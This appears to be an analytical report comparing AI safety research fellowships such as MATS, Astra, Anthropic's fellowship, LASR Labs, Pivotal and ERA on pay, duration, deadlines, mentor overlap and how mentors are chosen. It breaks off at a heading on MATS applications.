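In March 2025, Pivotal was still only "excited to explore" support for strong projects after the nine weeks. By November, fellows could get extensions of up to six months. Häberli and Tilman (2025) wrote in *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* that about 70% of recent fellows had continued with full funding. In a listing for Harvard students, Pivotal Research gave the same percentage, but only for fellows who had asked for an extension. Both statements can be true if every fellow asked, but the listing is more cautious. By April 2026, Pivotal was approving about 90% of requests and called extensions a substantial part of what it offered.

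Pivotal Research has announced a 15-week programme for the cohort starting on 18 January 2027, two weeks longer than LASR Labs' programme. If most fellows were going to extend anyway, it makes sense to plan for the extra time from the start. A longer main phase also gives those weeks to fellows who would not have asked for an extension or would have had to return to a job.

### The biodefence fellowship

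Pivotal Research last offered biosecurity as a general subject to its early 2025 cohort. In 2026 it brought the subject back as a separate programme, the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship, scheduled to run at LISA from 3 August to 2 October.

Biodefence protects people when efforts to prevent a dangerous outbreak fail. Pivotal Research suggested projects on pathogen detection, protective equipment, reducing infection in buildings, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines. It argued that AI would soon increase biological risks and that very few people worked on these defences. Chris Bakerlee, a biosecurity specialist at Coefficient Giving, has estimated that about 160 people work full-time on biological threats to humanity's survival, perhaps fewer than 30 of them on this kind of defence. If that is right, a cohort of at least 20 would be a large addition.

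But those 20 fellows need mentors from the same small field. Pivotal found 17, including people from Blueprint Biosecurity and SecureBio, which both work on biological threats, but it was unsure whether there would be enough mentors for a large cohort in later years. MATS found the same shortage in AI safety, and this field is even smaller.

The biodefence fellowship also focuses less on individual research. Pivotal often encourages group projects, and it wants organisers and builders as well as researchers because much of the work is not research. Extensions last up to two months instead of six. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter on catastrophic biological risks, reports a recommended grant for the fellowship in what appears to be Coefficient Giving's entry. Aman Patel, one of the mentors, works for Coefficient Giving, so mentors and funder overlap here as they do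 at Astra.

### A fellow's own question at ERA

ERA still selects fellows before matching them with mentors, as Pivotal used to do. Applicants for its winter 2027 fellowship, which runs from 18 January to 26 March, first answered short essay questions, which ERA expected to take about two hours. ERA planned to interview roughly the top fifth in late September, then hold a shorter second interview with the most promising candidates and contact their referees in early October. After making its final offers, it works with the new fellows on their project ideas and matches them with mentors, who differ for each cohort.

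ERA fellows have several weeks before they arrive in Cambridge to turn an idea into a project, which removes some of the disadvantage of starting without a project. In Cambridge, they have a mentor, a research manager and a desk for ten weeks. Carson Ezell, a fellow in 2024, valued being able to "openly and autonomously explore" ideas with little bureaucracy. The fellows ERA considers strongest can stay for at least another six months as Research Scholars, with full-time funding.

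ERA has three tracks. The technical track covers many of the same topics as LASR Labs, including evaluations, interpretability and AI control. In the governance track, fellows study how governments can cooperate and regulate AI, and how to hold AI companies to account. The third track, technical AI governance, applies technical work to governance. A regulator that sets rules for powerful models needs a way to identify which models are covered and check what their developers have done. Fellows study questions such as how chip makers and computing providers could help verify a developer's claims without exposing private information.

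In its winter call, ERA said that relatively little effort had gone into developing researchers who can work on both technical and policy questions. MATS and Pivotal also support governance research, but ERA gives technical governance its own track. It also hopes to attract lawyers, economists and security specialists who want to bring their expertise to AI. Letting fellows choose the question makes sense for these people, because a lawyer, for example, may know of a problem that no AI safety researcher would have thought to put on a mentor's list.

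ERA fellows risk finding that nobody suitable is free to advise them. ERA says there are "only a handful of mentors and organisations" working on its mission. It draws on the UK AI Security Institute, GovAI, AI companies and others as well as the University of Cambridge, which probably helps, but a fellow with an unusual question may still get a mentor who knows only part of the subject. Pivotal's applicants, by contrast, know from the start who will advise them.

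### What ERA gave up in 2024

ERA's fellows had an even wider choice of questions until the program narrowed to AI. ERA defended the change by pointing to AI research at the university and to its own office, Meridian. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub and several independent projects also worked there, which made it easier to find mentors and research managers. ERA also noted that four of the six alumni stories it highlighted were about people who had continued in AI safety, which it took as evidence that its AI alumni had done well. It conceded that this was little evidence of how fellows in other subjects had done.

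The former research manager for AI governance found the argument about Cambridge odd because the university centres that ERA named had been there for years, so they did not explain why it was narrowing its focus now. The former manager for climate change suggested that London might be a better place for AI governance, and that Cambridge's particular strength was collaboration between people who study different risks. Many fellows had said it was useful to have colleagues from other subjects. Most of the events the programme managed to organise were not about AI, yet people from every subject came.

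ERA also lost a way of bringing people into AI safety from other fields. According to the climate manager, three-quarters of the 2022 fellows in one non-AI subject later had jobs or PhD offers on existential risk from AI. That could be as few as three people out of four, so the percentage means little by itself. But the manager reasonably argued that someone who came to Cambridge to study climate change was less likely than the AI fellows to enter AI safety without ERA, so the programme may have made more difference to that person. The manager still leaned towards the switch, but was far from sure.

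ERA directed people with other interests to a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago. A reader also mentioned Pivotal, under its old name CHERI, which could still help with biosecurity. ERA has since shown some interest in returning to biology, mentioning a possible fellowship on AI and biology when it advertised for a programme manager. None of the fellowships that grew up around MATS has taken over the climate change or nuclear work.

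### A shared office in London and a university city

LASR Labs and Pivotal share the LISA office with Apollo Research, the policy institute IAPS, the machine learning course ARENA and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. Neither programme could easily bring these groups together alone. LISA holds talks and social events, and fellows can have lunch with people who might later offer them advice or a job. This is especially useful for Pivotal's fellows, because their mentors work elsewhere and mostly see them online. LASR Labs's fellows already have a team, but one from 2024 praised the office's sense of community and career opportunities.

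Sharing an office may have improved the research too. McKenzie and colleagues thank Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill for advice on their probes. He had led a closely related study at Apollo Research that used probes to detect deception. Apollo worked in the same office, and although the team could have emailed him, newcomers probably find it easier to approach an expert they might meet at work.

ERA has closer ties to a university. In 2024, its partners were the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and David Krueger's AI safety lab in the engineering department. Academics at such centres come from many disciplines, which suits fellows whose questions span technology and policy. LISA has more organisations that hire for AI safety work, so it may be the better place to look for a job.

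The difference is smaller than the programs' locations suggest, because researchers move and advise people in other cities. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov of the University of Cambridge mentored the LASR Labs team on the probe paper, so ERA's location did not give it exclusive access to Cambridge's researchers. Krueger, whose affiliation in the paper is Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, also supported the project.

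### Pivotal's referral to ERA

After Pivotal changed its matching in 2025, applicants could still ask it to find them a mentor, but it said this was no longer its main focus. In its call for applications, it "highly" recommended that anyone who wanted to be matched also apply to ERA, which suggests that it did not see ERA mainly as a rival. This is the most direct evidence that the British programmes divided the work between them. Pivotal concentrated on people who could already name a mentor they wanted, and it referred those who needed help finding one to a programme designed for them.

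Pivotal and ERA used different matching methods, but both accepted technical, governance and technical governance projects. Pivotal advised people to apply to both programmes, so both could spend time assessing the same person and make them an offer. In January 2027, the two will start on the same day, a week after LASR Labs, so anyone with offers from more than one of the three has had to turn at least one down.

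## Published terms compared

Five of the six programmes take in a new cohort in January 2027, and Astra's current cohort runs into February. The programmes quote pay by the week, by the month or as a lump sum, so the table converts each figure to a weekly one. Pivotal's pay, housing and extension terms come from its summer 2026 round, and its compute budget comes from the round before that. Anthropic's pay figure comes from its advertisement for economics and policy fellows.

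| | MATS | Astra | Anthropic | LASR Labs | Pivotal | ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Berkeley or London | Berkeley, with a second hub in London | San Francisco Bay Area, or remote in the US, UK or Canada | London | London | Cambridge |
| Dates | 19 Jan–10 Apr 2027 | 14 Sept 2026–5 Feb 2027 | From Jan 2027 | 11 Jan–9 Apr 2027 | From 18 Jan 2027 | 18 Jan–26 Mar 2027 |
| Length | 12 weeks | 5 months | 4 months | 13 weeks | 15 weeks | 10 weeks |
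| Deadline (2026) | 6 Sept | 3 May | 18 Oct | 20 Sept | – | 13 Sept |
| Pay | $6,400 a month | $8,400 a month | $4,615 or £3,440 a week | £15,000 | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows, for 9 weeks | £10,000 |
| Pay per week | 6,400 × 12 ÷ 52 = $1,477 | 8,400 × 12 ÷ 52 = $1,938 | $4,615 or £3,440 | 15,000 ÷ 13 = £1,154 | 6,000 ÷ 9 = £667; 8,000 ÷ 9 = £889 | 10,000 ÷ 10 = £1,000 |
| Housing | Covered | Not listed | Not listed | Paid from stipend | £2,000 if from outside London | ERA's pages differ |
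| Compute | Up to $16,000 a month (technical), $8,000 (other) | Up to $15,000 a month (empirical) | About $15,000 a month | – | £2,500 or more in total | Offered, sum not given |
| Work | Varies by stream | Individual project with a mentor | Individual or joint | Team of 3–4 | Individual or joint | Individual |
| Matching | Mentors rank applicants | With a mentor at the start (empirical); mentors screen applicants (strategy) | After admission | After admission, in week 0 | Mentor first | After admission |
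| Subjects | Technical safety, security, governance, strategy, biosecurity, founding | Technical safety; strategy and governance | Safety, security, machine learning, economics and policy | Technical safety | Technical safety, governance, technical governance, AI and biology | Technical safety, governance, technical governance |
| Extension | 6–12 months | Not listed | Possible | Not listed | Up to 6 months | 6 months or more for top fellows |
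| Visas | J-1 support | J-1 and student work permission | No sponsorship | UK exchange visa support | – | Support |

### What the pay is worth

Anthropic pays far more than anyone else. It offers $4,615 a week for January, equivalent to $240,000 a year. It previously advertised $3,850, or £2,310 for fellows in Britain, so the dollar rate has risen by 20% and the British rate by 49%. The old rates implied an exchange rate of $1.67 to the pound and the new ones imply $1.34, so Anthropic used to pay fellows in Britain less than those in America and now seems to pay them about the same.

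The LASR Labs stipend of £15,000 comes to about $1,550 a week at $1.34 to the pound, slightly more than MATS pays in cash. But MATS also covers housing, while LASR Labs expects fellows to pay for living in London out of their stipend. Food makes less difference, since MATS, LASR Labs, Pivotal and ERA all provide at least some meals and Astra's fellows can eat together at Constellation.

In Berkeley, Constellation pays Astra fellows $2,000 a month more than MATS pays, but its current terms, unlike those of MATS, do not include housing. MATS therefore leaves fellows better off if they would otherwise spend more than $2,000 a month on rent, but not if they already live nearby. The difference in pay was $3,400 a month in the autumn, when MATS paid $5,000.

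MATS may count a month as four weeks when it states its stipend. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), an independent directory, still lists the stipend as $1,250 a week. That matches the $15,000 MATS paid for 12 weeks in summer 2026, but it equals $5,000 a month only if a month has four weeks. With four-week months, the new rate is $1,600 a week rather than $1,477.

ERA's offer is harder to value because its pages disagree about housing. *About the Fellowship* and the call for winter 2027 both list a £10,000 stipend, visa support, meals during working hours and travel, but not housing. ERA's home page still lists lodging. The call is probably the better guide because it is more specific and gives the size of the stipend, but applicants should ask ERA whether housing is included. Ten weeks' rent in Cambridge could easily take a quarter of the stipend.

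The American programmes offer much larger computing budgets. MATS, Astra and Anthropic all give technical fellows around $15,000 a month for computing. Häberli and Tilman put Pivotal's computing budget at £2,500 or more for nine weeks, roughly a tenth of the American monthly rate. A fellow can do a lot of interpretability work on small open models for £2,500, but experiments that train or repeatedly query large models would soon use it up.

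Visa rules matter more than pay for many applicants. Anthropic pays $4,615 a week but does not sponsor visas, so a Brazilian or Indian engineer without a work permit cannot accept its offer. MATS supports the J-1, an American visa for exchange visitors. Constellation supports the J-1 and the schemes that let foreign students at American universities work in their field. LASR Labs uses Britain's Government Authorised Exchange scheme.

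### Where the programmes grew alike

In early 2025 the main phases ranged from about eight weeks to 26, and they now range from ten to about 21. Some of the shorter programmes have become longer. *Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, a listing for ERA, gives eight weeks, from 2 February to 27 March, while Opportunities Corners' *Fully Funded ERA Summer Fellowship 2026 in Cambridge, UK* gives ten. Pivotal went from nine weeks to 15 in one step. Anthropic's programme, which was the longest, went from six months in its pilot to four.

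Astra now has the longest term, but its fellows don't necessarily stay longer than before. The January 2026 cohort had three months at Constellation, with a possible three-month extension. The current cohort has five months, from 14 September to 5 February, according to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities. Constellation seems to have built most of the extension into the main programme, much as Pivotal has done with its 15 weeks.

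MATS kept its extension separate from its initial program. For the winter 2026 cohort, MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* described extensions of four to six months for select fellows. Extensions now last six to 12 months, at $7,680 a month. LASR Labs runs for 13 weeks and, unlike the other programs, includes no extension in its terms, though many of its alumni have continued working with their mentors.

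Research managers have also become standard at fellowships other than Anthropic's, though LASR Labs offers similar support instead. Anthropic's terms mention only mentors, who may need less help because they and the fellows work on the company's own priorities.

The programmes still differ in how fellows work and who chooses the research question. Only LASR Labs has fellows work in teams, and only Anthropic's programme follows a single company's priorities. Pivotal dropped ERA's order of matching just as the two programmes were becoming more alike in subject. Length, extensions and management have spread more easily, probably because a programme can copy them without changing what kind of fellow it is for.

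### One winter's calendar

A person can attend several of these programmes in sequence, but the deadlines make some sequences easier than others. Pivotal finished its summer programme on 28 August 2026, nine days before the MATS deadline for January, so its fellows could apply to MATS, ERA and LASR Labs with finished or nearly finished work. The autumn programme at MATS, from 28 September to 4 December, also fits between a Pivotal summer and any January start, but MATS closed applications for it on 7 June, three weeks before Pivotal's fellows arrived in London.

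Fellows in the autumn MATS cohort had the same problem with the following round. The ERA and LASR Labs deadlines passed before they started work in Berkeley or London, but they could apply to Anthropic until 18 October. Astra fellows are free from 5 February, too late for the January cohorts. They and people who finish at ERA in March or LASR Labs in April could join MATS on 1 June or the next LASR Labs cohort, which cleverhack lists for June to September. Most of the autumn MATS fellows will be busy with extensions by then.

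The January programmes overlap almost completely. LASR Labs, ERA, Pivotal and MATS start within nine days of each other, and Anthropic's cohort also starts that month. Start dates were more spread out the previous winter, when MATS and Astra planned to start on 5 January 2026 and ERA on 2 February, while Pivotal started on 9 February.

The deadlines used to be further apart as well. For winter 2026, they were 26 September for Astra, 2 October for MATS, 30 October for ERA and 30 November for Pivotal. Constellation planned to send Astra acceptances on 6 November, so rejected applicants still had more than three weeks to apply to Pivotal. For winter 2027, MATS, ERA and LASR Labs closed on three successive Sundays in September. Anyone who wanted to try all three had to apply before hearing back from any of them, and strong candidates are now more likely to hold several offers for the same months.

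MATS and ERA also now close applications much longer before their programmes start. For winter 2026, both planned to start 95 days after the deadline. For winter 2027, the gap is 135 days at MATS and 127 at ERA. Competition may be one reason, since employers who want the same recruits often hire earlier and earlier to get an answer before their rivals make an offer. Both programmes also had other reasons to begin selection earlier, because visas take months and MATS has added central tests and more rounds of selection. The bunching suggests that their applicants overlap more than they used to, but it doesn't show that anyone planned it.

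### Rising pay and competition for applicants

Pay has risen, as one would expect if the programmes were competing for applicants. LASR Labs raised its stipend for January 2027 by 36%, from £11,000 (£846 a week) to £15,000. MATS raised its monthly rate by 28% between the autumn and winter cohorts. Pivotal raised its pay earlier, from £5,000 in early 2025 to £6,000 or £8,000 a year later, although part of that increase may have made up for less generous accommodation.

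LASR Labs provides the best evidence that fellowships compete on pay. In summer 2026 a newcomer to London could get £846 a week there, or £889 at Pivotal with housing money included. The governance programme in GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026* paid £11,000 for 12 weeks, or £917 a week. LASR Labs paid the least of the three, although it was asking for machine learning engineers, who have the best alternatives. Its new rate is above the £1,000 a week at ERA and at LawAI, a research group on law and AI, and above the £1,111 that a senior Pivotal fellow got in the summer with housing money included. A programme that was losing candidates over money would make this kind of increase.

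LASR Labs raised its £11,000 stipend by 36% between two consecutive cohorts without giving a reason. London living costs could explain why £11,000 was too little, but not an increase of that size in six months. LASR Labs may have found the money to correct a stipend that had long been too low.

Competition explains the history of pay at MATS less well. MATS paid $30 an hour in early 2024, or $1,200 for a 40-hour week, and $1,250 a week in summer 2026. In between, Anthropic and OpenAI announced their fellowships, Astra returned and the British programmes expanded. If MATS had been losing many applicants over pay, it would probably have responded before the autumn of 2026. It may also have raised pay to narrow the gap between the main phase and extensions. Extensions already paid $7,680 a month, which was 54% more than the main phase. The difference is now 20%.

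The apparent rise in Astra's stipend mostly reflects a change in what it has to cover. Constellation paid the first cohort $30 an hour and also covered housing and travel. The current stipend is about $3,200 a month higher, but fellows have to find their own housing, and rent in Berkeley could use up most of the difference.

More funding probably explains a good part of the increases at MATS. Its compute budget grew much faster than its stipend, from $12,000 for the entire summer 2026 programme to as much as $16,000 a month for technical fellows in winter 2027. A programme mainly worried about losing people over pay would have put more of that money into stipends. But researchers choosing between offers may care more about compute than about another few hundred dollars a week, and MATS's maximum compute budget is now slightly above the $15,000 a month at both Astra and Anthropic. The budgets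 may be similar because the programmes are competing, or because similar experiments cost similar amounts.

Some fellowships pay experienced people more. Pivotal pays senior fellows a third more than others, and LawAI may pay more for exceptional experience. Anthropic's rate falls within the range MATS pays in its separate residency for independent researchers, which cleverhack reports as $155,000 to $285,000 a year. Anthropic is paying fellows like experienced staff, which makes sense if it hopes to attract people who would have to leave such jobs to become fellows. LASR Labs pays everyone the same stipend, regardless of seniority.

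None of the independent programmes comes close to matching Anthropic's pay. Anthropic raised its British rate by £1,130 a week, which is almost as much as the entire LASR Labs stipend. The independent programmes may rely on applicants who want a particular mentor, a subject outside Anthropic's priorities, or a career elsewhere. If pay decided where people went, these programmes would get only the applicants Anthropic had rejected or could not legally take.

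The calls for applications list what each programme offered, but not who turned down which offer. LASR Labs presumably knows how many people refused a place at £846 a week and where they went instead. If most of them chose better-paid fellowships, competition is the most likely reason for the extra £4,000. If they chose PhDs and jobs, LASR Labs would have had trouble recruiting even without MATS, Pivotal or ERA.

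## Mentor lists and mentor applications

The evidence is mixed on whether the fellowships competed for mentors as well as for applicants. MATS considered mentor time its scarcest resource, and every new programme needed experienced researchers to mentor part-time. Some names and employers appear on more than one programme's mentor list, which suggests competition. But MATS has also turned away a large share of the people who offered to mentor, which suggests there were enough mentors for all the programmes.

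### Astra and MATS in the winter of 2023–24

In its reply to Constellation's announcement of Astra, MATS named the four mentors the two programmes shared that winter: Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Ethan Perez and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and Owain Evans, now of Truthful AI.

The overlap seems to have been smaller in the end. Of the four, only Hubinger was among the 23 mentors MATS named in its report on that winter. Shlegeris gave two seminars to the MATS fellows and Evans gave one, which takes far less time than ten weeks of supervision. Perez had still been working with earlier MATS fellows during their autumn extension.

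Astra may have drawn these mentors away from MATS. Shlegeris had mentored at MATS, where Aryan Bhatt was his fellow. But MATS was short of money that winter, so it may have had few places for other mentors.

MATS also asked its mentors what they would otherwise have done that winter. Some would have mentored for a different programme, and MATS thought they might have meant one of Constellation's. This is the most direct evidence that MATS and Astra wanted the same mentors, though MATS did not say how many gave that answer. More commonly, mentors gave up time for their own research. Of those who replied, 74% said mentoring took time from projects they were pursuing anyway, so MATS was probably competing with that research more than with Astra.

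Apart from the mentors they shared, the programmes had different kinds of mentor. The MATS list included Davidad, whose approach a reader had said was missing from Astra, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents.

### Names and employers that recur in 2026

Constellation listed 45 Astra mentors as of 22 November 2026, on a page that still showed the timetable for the January 2026 cohort. MATS also listed at least nine of them as mentors for its summer 2026, autumn 2026 or winter 2027 cohorts. Four work at Redwood, and MATS's *Redwood Research* names them all: Shlegeris, Bhatt, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* lists Joe Benton among its 13 named mentors, all of whom work at Anthropic. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, Dave Banerjee of IAPS and Mauricio Baker of RAND lead or share streams in MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*,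 which covers winter 2027. MATS also lists Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum.

A fifth of Astra's mentors also appear at MATS, including six of the 11 empirical mentors but only three of the 34 in strategy and governance. The two programs still share mentors mainly in technical research, as they did in the first winter.

Nine is a minimum, because MATS names some streams after an organisation or a subject. The Safe AI Forum has a stream at MATS and four mentors at Astra. MATS's *Autumn 2026* includes a stream that builds on *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project, which produced that scenario, has four mentors at Astra. If all eight of these Astra mentors also mentored for MATS, the overlap in strategy and governance would rise to 11 of 34, still well below the empirical share.

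Astra's list is incomplete as well. Gould, an Astra fellow since January 2026, names two Redwood mentors, Stastny and Alex Mallen, on a CV. Mallen is not on Astra's list but is one of the Redwood mentors at MATS.

The British programmes share fewer mentors with the others. Opportunities for Youth's *PivotalResearch Fellowship 2026 in London* (2026) names five of Pivotal's mentors for summer 2026. Two of them are also MATS mentors, Adam Kaufman of Redwood in the same summer and Cozmin Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute in winter 2027. Aman Patel, who mentored for Pivotal's biodefence fellowship, has a MATS biosecurity stream this winter. LASR Labs named 12 different supervisors across its two calls for applications in 2026, and one of them, David Africa, has a MATS stream for winter 2027. Astra's list includes none of the 12 LASR supervisors and none of the five Pivotal mentors.

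ERA's public list stops at 2024 because it finds mentors after it has admitted its fellows. ERA's *2024 Mentors* lists 27 mentors for 2023 and 2024, at least six of whom have also mentored for another of these programmes. Many of the rest are unlike anyone on the other lists. They include two law professors and a retired vice admiral who commanded the US Seventh Fleet. ERA knows its fellows' research questions before it looks for mentors, which probably helps it find people outside the usual pool of mentors.

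The older lists also show mentors earlier in their careers. Korbak was still a PhD student when he mentored for ERA in 2023. Bhatt went from Astra fellow to Astra and MATS mentor in under three years. A new programme takes up mentors' time, but its fellows can become mentors themselves a few years later.

The same employers appear on mentor lists far more often than the same individuals do. The table counts the mentors named for each employer in 2026, including the MATS cohort that starts in January 2027. A "team stream" is a stream that MATS lists under an employer's name without naming individual mentors.

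| Employer | Astra | MATS | Pivotal | LASR Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 | 11 | 1 | – |
| Anthropic | 1 | 13 | – | 1, also at Cambridge |
| UK AI Security Institute | – | 2, plus 2 team streams | 1 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | – | Yes, number not given | 1 | 3, one also at FAR.AI |
| Apollo Research | – | 2 team streams | Yes, number not given | 1 |
| SecureBio | 1 | 1 team stream | 2 | – |

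The UK AI Security Institute has the widest reach, as its staff have mentored for all three British programmes and for MATS. In addition to the mentors in the table, two of its researchers, Rob Kirk and Alex Souly, worked with an Oxford undergraduate, according to ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*. If programmes compete for mentors, they compete largely for the time of people at a few employers like these.

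### What a name on two lists can mean

Kaufman is the mentor most likely to have been wanted by two programmes at once. The summer 2026 MATS cohort overlapped with all nine weeks of Pivotal's, so he could not give MATS the hours he spent with Pivotal fellows. But MATS also listed ten of his Redwood colleagues, and Redwood assigns projects to its MATS fellows by default, so a colleague could have taken the fellows he had no time for. MATS would have lost mentoring time only if the whole Redwood team was already busy.

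Other mentors worked with different programmes at different times of year. Kirk supervised at LASR Labs in winter 2026 and worked with the ERA fellow that summer. Ududec's work with Pivotal was due to end almost five months before the MATS winter cohort begins. Jesse Hoogland and Stephen Casper mentored for MATS in early 2024 and for ERA later that year. Mentors like these increase the number of fellows the field can train, because the second programme uses months in which the first has no new cohort.

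Extensions leave mentors with less free time between programmes than the programme dates suggest. In 2024 the MATS extension lasted until 19 July, so Hoogland and Casper may still have been mentoring MATS fellows when ERA was looking for mentors. Extensions are longer now, so a researcher who seems to be free may still meet weekly with a fellow from the previous programme.

A name can also appear twice because an employer sends the same team to two programmes. The 11 Redwood mentors from the summer appear again in a later version of MATS's *Redwood Research*, apparently for the autumn, and four of them are on Astra's list. Redwood can use both programmes to find people for the same research on AI control. Benton and Korbak similarly take part in Astra through their companies' own fellowships. Six of the nine names that Astra and MATS share come from these three employers, and in those cases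 the employer, more than the mentor, may have decided to join a second programme.

Mentor lists also don't show how many fellows each mentor has. A mentor on Astra's list could have one fellow, several, or none that season, while a LASR Labs supervisor has a team. MATS planned for an average of 1.2 fellows per mentor in summer 2026, but the number varies widely between mentors. In winter 2024–25, the typical MATS fellow shared a mentor with two others, up from one the summer before. Kaufman might have had three fellows at MATS and one at Pivotal, which would be a heavy load for a full-time researcher, or only the one at Pivotal, which would mean no competition.

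### More offers to mentor than places

For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor at MATS. Together they expected to take 223 fellows, or about 2.8 for each of MATS's roughly 80 places. For the next cohort, which had 57 mentors, MATS's *Summer 2025* gives 115 applications to mentor.

The share of mentor applicants that MATS accepts has fallen from 100% in summer 2022 to 27% for winter 2026. The 2022 figure exaggerates the fall, because MATS had only seven mentors then and probably approached most of them itself. If MATS took about as many mentors in winter 2026 as it had the previous summer, the 27% rate would imply about 210 applications, almost twice as many as for summer 2025.

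Mentor applicants requested 223 fellows in total, but some might have struggled to find time for them all once the programme started. Each applicant only had to say how many fellows they would expect to accept on average, and the answers come to 2.6 per person. Even if only half the requests were realistic, they would still have exceeded the places available.

MATS set the number of places largely by its budget, so that winter it was short of funded places rather than people who wanted to mentor. In summer 2025 alone it turned down about 58 prospective mentors, more than Astra currently lists. Applicants it turned down could have mentored elsewhere, but how many went on to Astra, Pivotal or ERA is unknown, because MATS doesn't publish the names of people it rejects.

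The other programmes do advertise for mentors. In 2025, ERA asked anyone interested to submit a name, an email address and a research area. Pivotal advertised on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* for mentors to supervise a fellow for 15 weeks, with a deadline of 16 September 2026. It offered to handle the computing, visas and administration. The advertisement listed governance, technical governance, the overlap of AI with biology, and "related areas", but did not name technical safety. Pivotal may have needed mentors most in the subjects it listed. MATS was also taking mentor applications that autumn for its winter and summer 2027 cohorts.

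Some of the programmes have ties to one another. Ryan Kidd, one of the two executive directors of MATS, advises Pivotal and sits on the board of LISA, where Pivotal and LASR Labs have their desks. Since Pivotal has him as an adviser, it probably does not see MATS mainly as a rival for mentors. These ties would also make it easy for MATS to refer good mentors it had no place for, though there is no record of how often that happens.

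### How MATS chooses among them

In the winter of 2023–24 the MATS executives chose the mentors themselves. A year later they had an advisory board. MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They came from safety non-profits, policy think tanks, grantmakers and the safety teams of AI companies.

Prospective mentors described their field, their research and mentoring experience, the projects they might supervise and the number of fellows they wanted. Advisers rated applicants out of ten, mostly those in their own areas, and recommended how many fellows each should have. They could also state their confidence and add comments. Every applicant received ratings from at least three advisers, except one who had applied late, and the median applicant had four ratings.

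MATS then averaged the scores, allowing for the advisers' confidence and conflicts of interest. It generally accepted everyone who scored seven or more. It also accepted some applicants who scored between five and seven to widen the range of research, partly because its 12 advisers might share biases. It gave specialist advisers' scores more weight in neglected subjects. Returning mentors' allocations of fellows also depended on ratings from their previous fellows and from MATS research managers.

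MATS accepted a smaller share of the applicants who worked on interpretability than of those who worked on evaluations or on oversight and control. It had said it wanted less interpretability after the previous winter, so it may have rejected some interpretability researchers for reasons that had little to do with their ability.

At first, MATS published only figures on where the advisers worked and what they specialised in, not their names. A reader objected that these figures did little to help anyone decide whether to trust the process. Having worked at a leading AI company, for example, is little evidence of an adviser's good judgement. The reader wanted more specific information or, ideally, a list of names, so that particular people would be accountable.

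MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisers without their consent. It compared the system to anonymous peer review, in which referees can be frank because the author cannot retaliate, and the integrity of the process depends on the editors. In this comparison, MATS and its main funders filled the editors' role. The reader answered that anonymous review is fairly recent in the history of science and does not have a strong record, and suggested letting advisers choose whether to be named. MATS later published the names of some advisers for winter 2024–25 and summer 2025.

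This was a sensible compromise. Advisers would find it hard to be frank about a colleague if their individual scores were public, but a list of names does not reveal the scores. The names matter more now that so many mentors come from a few employers. An adviser whose team wants fellows, or whose organisation supplies mentors to another programme, has an interest in who gets places at MATS. MATS took account of conflicts of interest, but outsiders cannot check for them without knowing who the advisers are.

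Advisers' tastes also affect who counts as a good mentor, so some of the rejected applicants might have scored above seven with a different set of 12 advisers. In a later discussion, a commenter writing on behalf of MATS agreed that more and more of its mentors care mainly about how well a fellow can carry out research, usually in machine learning, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. The commenter considered this an advantage, while a critic thought it reflected the needs of large organisations that want to hire machine learning researchers.

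### Willing, highly rated and available

Many people are willing to mentor, and their number seems to be growing. Advisers rate fewer of them highly, and each of those can give only a few hours a week. MATS's rejections mostly concern the wider pool of willing mentors, while its complaint about mentor time concerns the limited hours of the highly rated ones.

The line between the first two groups depends partly on money. MATS chose its cut-offs of five and seven partly to get about 80 fellows. With twice the budget, it could have lowered them and accepted mentors who had just missed out. A rejection by MATS therefore doesn't mean that someone would be a poor mentor for ERA or Pivotal. Some rejected applicants may well be excellent mentors whose subject MATS had already covered.

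More funding does less to increase the time mentors have available. In the winter of 2023–24, mentors spent a median of two hours a week, and an average of three, communicating with each fellow. Pivotal now asks mentors for two to four hours a week over 15 weeks, or 30 to 60 hours per fellow, and they also help interview shortlisted candidates. An employer might let a researcher do this once a year, but is less likely to allow it every season and for several programmes.

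Programmes have tried to make better use of mentors' time. Research managers take over some of the routine progress checks, and Perez said their notes gave him "almost all of the value" of his individual check-ins. The median mentor that winter gained only four productive hours over the whole programme. The teams at LASR Labs probably save mentors more time. Arthur Conmy, a MATS mentor in summer 2026, meets his fellows as a group for an hour a week and arranges other meetings as needed. A biosecurity mentor in the autumn cohort planned to share supervision with a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student.

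Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, has mentored for MATS since its early years and, according to MATS, has worked with about 60 fellows. For winter 2023–24, he took 30 people into a month of remote training and kept ten for the main programme. In summer 2026, Conmy, another mentor in the same field, planned to interview people from Nanda's trial stage whom Nanda could not take on.

For its founding track, MATS also recruited mentors who run organisations or invest in them. A group of partners at Halcyon, an investor, offered to meet for 45 minutes every two weeks, with more meetings if needed. These mentors would not otherwise have supervised machine learning papers, so recruiting them did not take mentors from Astra's empirical stream or LASR Labs.

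The programmes are most likely to have competed for highly rated technical researchers at places like Redwood, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, who are in demand at several programmes and have their own research to do. In strategy and governance, Astra found most of its 34 mentors with little visible overlap with MATS, and ERA found lawyers and others whom no other programme had listed.

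A suitable mentor may be unavailable. In *My reflections on doing a research fellowship*, a fellow with a legal background describes looking for someone to supervise work on the liability of AI companies under British law. Because the work was legal, a long list of willing machine learning researchers would not have helped. Three or four people seemed suitable but were unavailable, and the fellow found a mentor only near the start of the programme.

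## Admissions figures and applicants' accounts

The fellowships have far more applicants than mentors and reject nearly all applicants. The programmes hardly compete for applicants unless the same people apply to several of them, in which case they may all be pursuing the same few and rejecting everyone else. None of the six programmes reports how many of its applicants also applied elsewhere, so the evidence comes from application counts, acceptance rates and a few applicants' written accounts.

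### Applications to MATS

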